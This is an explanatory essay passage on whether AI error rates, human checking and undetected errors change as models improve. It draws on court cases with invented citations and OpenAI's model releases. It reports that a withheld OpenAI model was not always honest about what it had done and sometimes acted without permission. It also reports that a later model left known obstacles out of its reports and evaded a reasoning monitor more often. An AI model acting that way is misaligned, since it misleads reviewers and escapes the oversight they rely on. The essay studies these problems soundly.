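It is less clear how far the gains carry over to tasks without such checks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models given extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields. In a controlled experiment using only mathematics problems, the gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, carried over well, but training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks.

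These results show that some kinds of training can help on tasks beyond those used in training. But a program could score the answers to those other tasks, so the results don't show whether the training would improve a clinical note or a piece of advice. There may be a similar limit in the agent study, where reliability improved less on the open-ended GAIA tasks than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

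### A newer model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help, but worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

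The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "laziness". In a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task becomes difficult. A model that gives up less often has more opportunities to overstep its instructions, so training for one quality can harm the other. A test that measured only whether the model finished its tasks would have shown the improvement but not the harm.

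OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI says the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

The GPT-6.2 models' honesty about their own work did not improve in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to a summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading a monitor of its written reasoning.

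These weaknesses matter for checking because reviewers often rely on an agent's own account of its work. If the agent doesn't mention that a step failed, the reviewer is less likely to look for the problem. As a result, reviewers can miss a larger share of errors even as the agent makes fewer of them.

One company's models can't establish a general trend, and GPT-6.2 Astra was good enough for OpenAI to release. But OpenAI has added checks as its models have become more capable. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that this slows its releases. OpenAI also monitors every internal model that uses tools. Many of these measures address agents that break into other systems, which is a different danger from a wrong date in an essay, so a company could need more security for its agents even if its chatbot's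 facts need less checking.

### Whether a model can take over its own checking

The third step is also partly true. Models that solve more problems are generally better at checking answers, and reasoning models correct many mistakes before they answer. But the error rate of the final answers already includes this benefit. The remaining errors are ones the model didn't notice or failed to fix. Another model may miss them too, because capable models increasingly make the same mistakes.

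The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about invented citations and similar errors. According to the database, two lawyers in the well-known 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca* cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

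Better models haven't made it safe to submit AI output without checking it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and submitted the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either didn't appear in the original rulings or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

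Even if models learned to check themselves almost perfectly, checking would still happen, but inside the model, where outsiders would find it harder to measure how many errors got through.

### Fewer errors per output, but more outputs

A falling error rate doesn't guarantee that fewer errors reach people. With $N$ outputs, an error rate $e$ and a miss rate $m$, the number of undetected errors is

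$$U = N \times e \times m$$

If use grows tenfold while the error rate falls fivefold, the number of undetected errors doubles:

| Situation | Outputs | Error rate | Miss rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 million | 5% | 20% | 10,000 |
| More use, better model | 10 million | 1% | 20% | 20,000 |
| The same, with errors that are harder to see | 10 million | 1% | 50% | 50,000 |

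The total number of undetected errors falls only if the product of the error rate and the miss rate falls by a larger factor than use grows. A person whose own use hasn't changed is still better off in both of the later situations, because the share of outputs with an undetected error falls from 1% to 0.2% in the second row and 0.5% in the third.

The error rate is the right measure for somebody choosing a tool. The total number of errors matters more to institutions that receive everyone's errors, such as courts and scientific journals. AI can therefore become more accurate for its users while causing more trouble for these institutions.

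### Counting invented citations in court

Charlotin's database is probably the best-known count of AI errors in real use. Jones (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a system safety mailing list, reported a total of 212 cases as of 16 July 2025. By June 2026 the total was 1,600, according to The Straits Times. Both counts are worldwide, and 1,116 of the 1,600 cases came from the United States.

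Charlotin's list grew fastest in percentage terms at the start. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported a rise from 149 cases in early June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, or about three new cases a day. The list then grew by about five cases a day, reaching 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. The October count comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal software.

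These totals don't show how many cases arose in each period, because Charlotin can add old decisions when he learns of them. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives 574 US cases for the first half of 2026 and 526 for all of 2025. But Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports new research that found the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

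Neither the rise nor the fall shows how often AI tools make mistakes. Nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI, so there is no total to divide the cases by. One case can also contain many false citations. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material, which leaves out errors nobody noticed.

Courts may also have become better at finding these errors. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the rise, because better detection should have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024 too. But better detection would mostly add new cases, since judges and opposing lawyers usually check a filing while the case is active and have little reason to go back to it later.

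The recent fall also has several possible explanations. The models may have improved, or more lawyers may be checking their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions one amendment to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Some third-quarter decisions may also not have reached the researchers yet.

To estimate an error rate, researchers have to check every answer to a known set of questions. The UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that search for documents before answering. Those figures describe older tools, but unlike the number of court cases, they are error rates.

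Legal cases involving AI errors are useful for showing which checks would have helped. Legal Reader describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were citations of cases that don't exist and 20% were false quotations, so a lookup in a complete legal database could have caught nearly three quarters of them. Another 26% misrepresented real cases, and catching those requires someone to read the decision. In 60% of the US cases, the people responsible were representing themselves, and they may not have had access to a complete legal database.

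### Harder tasks or the same ones

People tend to give better systems harder work, which can keep the error rate from falling. Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of five hours and fails at a constant rate, as in Ord's model. It fails on 6.7% of half-hour tasks. If the horizon doubles to ten hours, it fails on only 3.4% of them. But if users then give the agent one-hour tasks, the failure rate stays at 6.7%.

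The improvement still helped, because users now get twice as much work from each successful task. They could also have kept their tasks the same. An accounting office that sorts the same kinds of invoice every month gets the full benefit of a lower error rate, and it can confirm the drop with its old marked examples.

Harder tests can hide this kind of progress. When Artificial Analysis removed easy questions from AA-Omniscience, most models scored lower, although they hadn't become worse at the old questions. The argument from scale is therefore stronger for someone whose task stays the same than the latest benchmark scores suggest.

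Users with fixed tasks may still choose to take the benefit of better models as lower costs instead of fewer errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. An office that moves its invoices to a less expensive model may save money but have the same error rate. A new version can also be worse at a particular task, so the office needs to rerun its marked examples before it switches.

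A system's error rate on a fixed task could eventually fall so low that checking every output costs more than it saves. Users have to check many outputs first to know whether it has. A sample of 300 outputs with no errors suggests a rate below about 1%, which may be low enough for sorting invoices that somebody will see again before paying.

For dangerous work, the sample needed to show that a system is reliable quickly becomes too large to be practical. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the strictest level of one industrial safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 independent trials without a dangerous failure. A sample from one model is also only weak evidence about the next, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.
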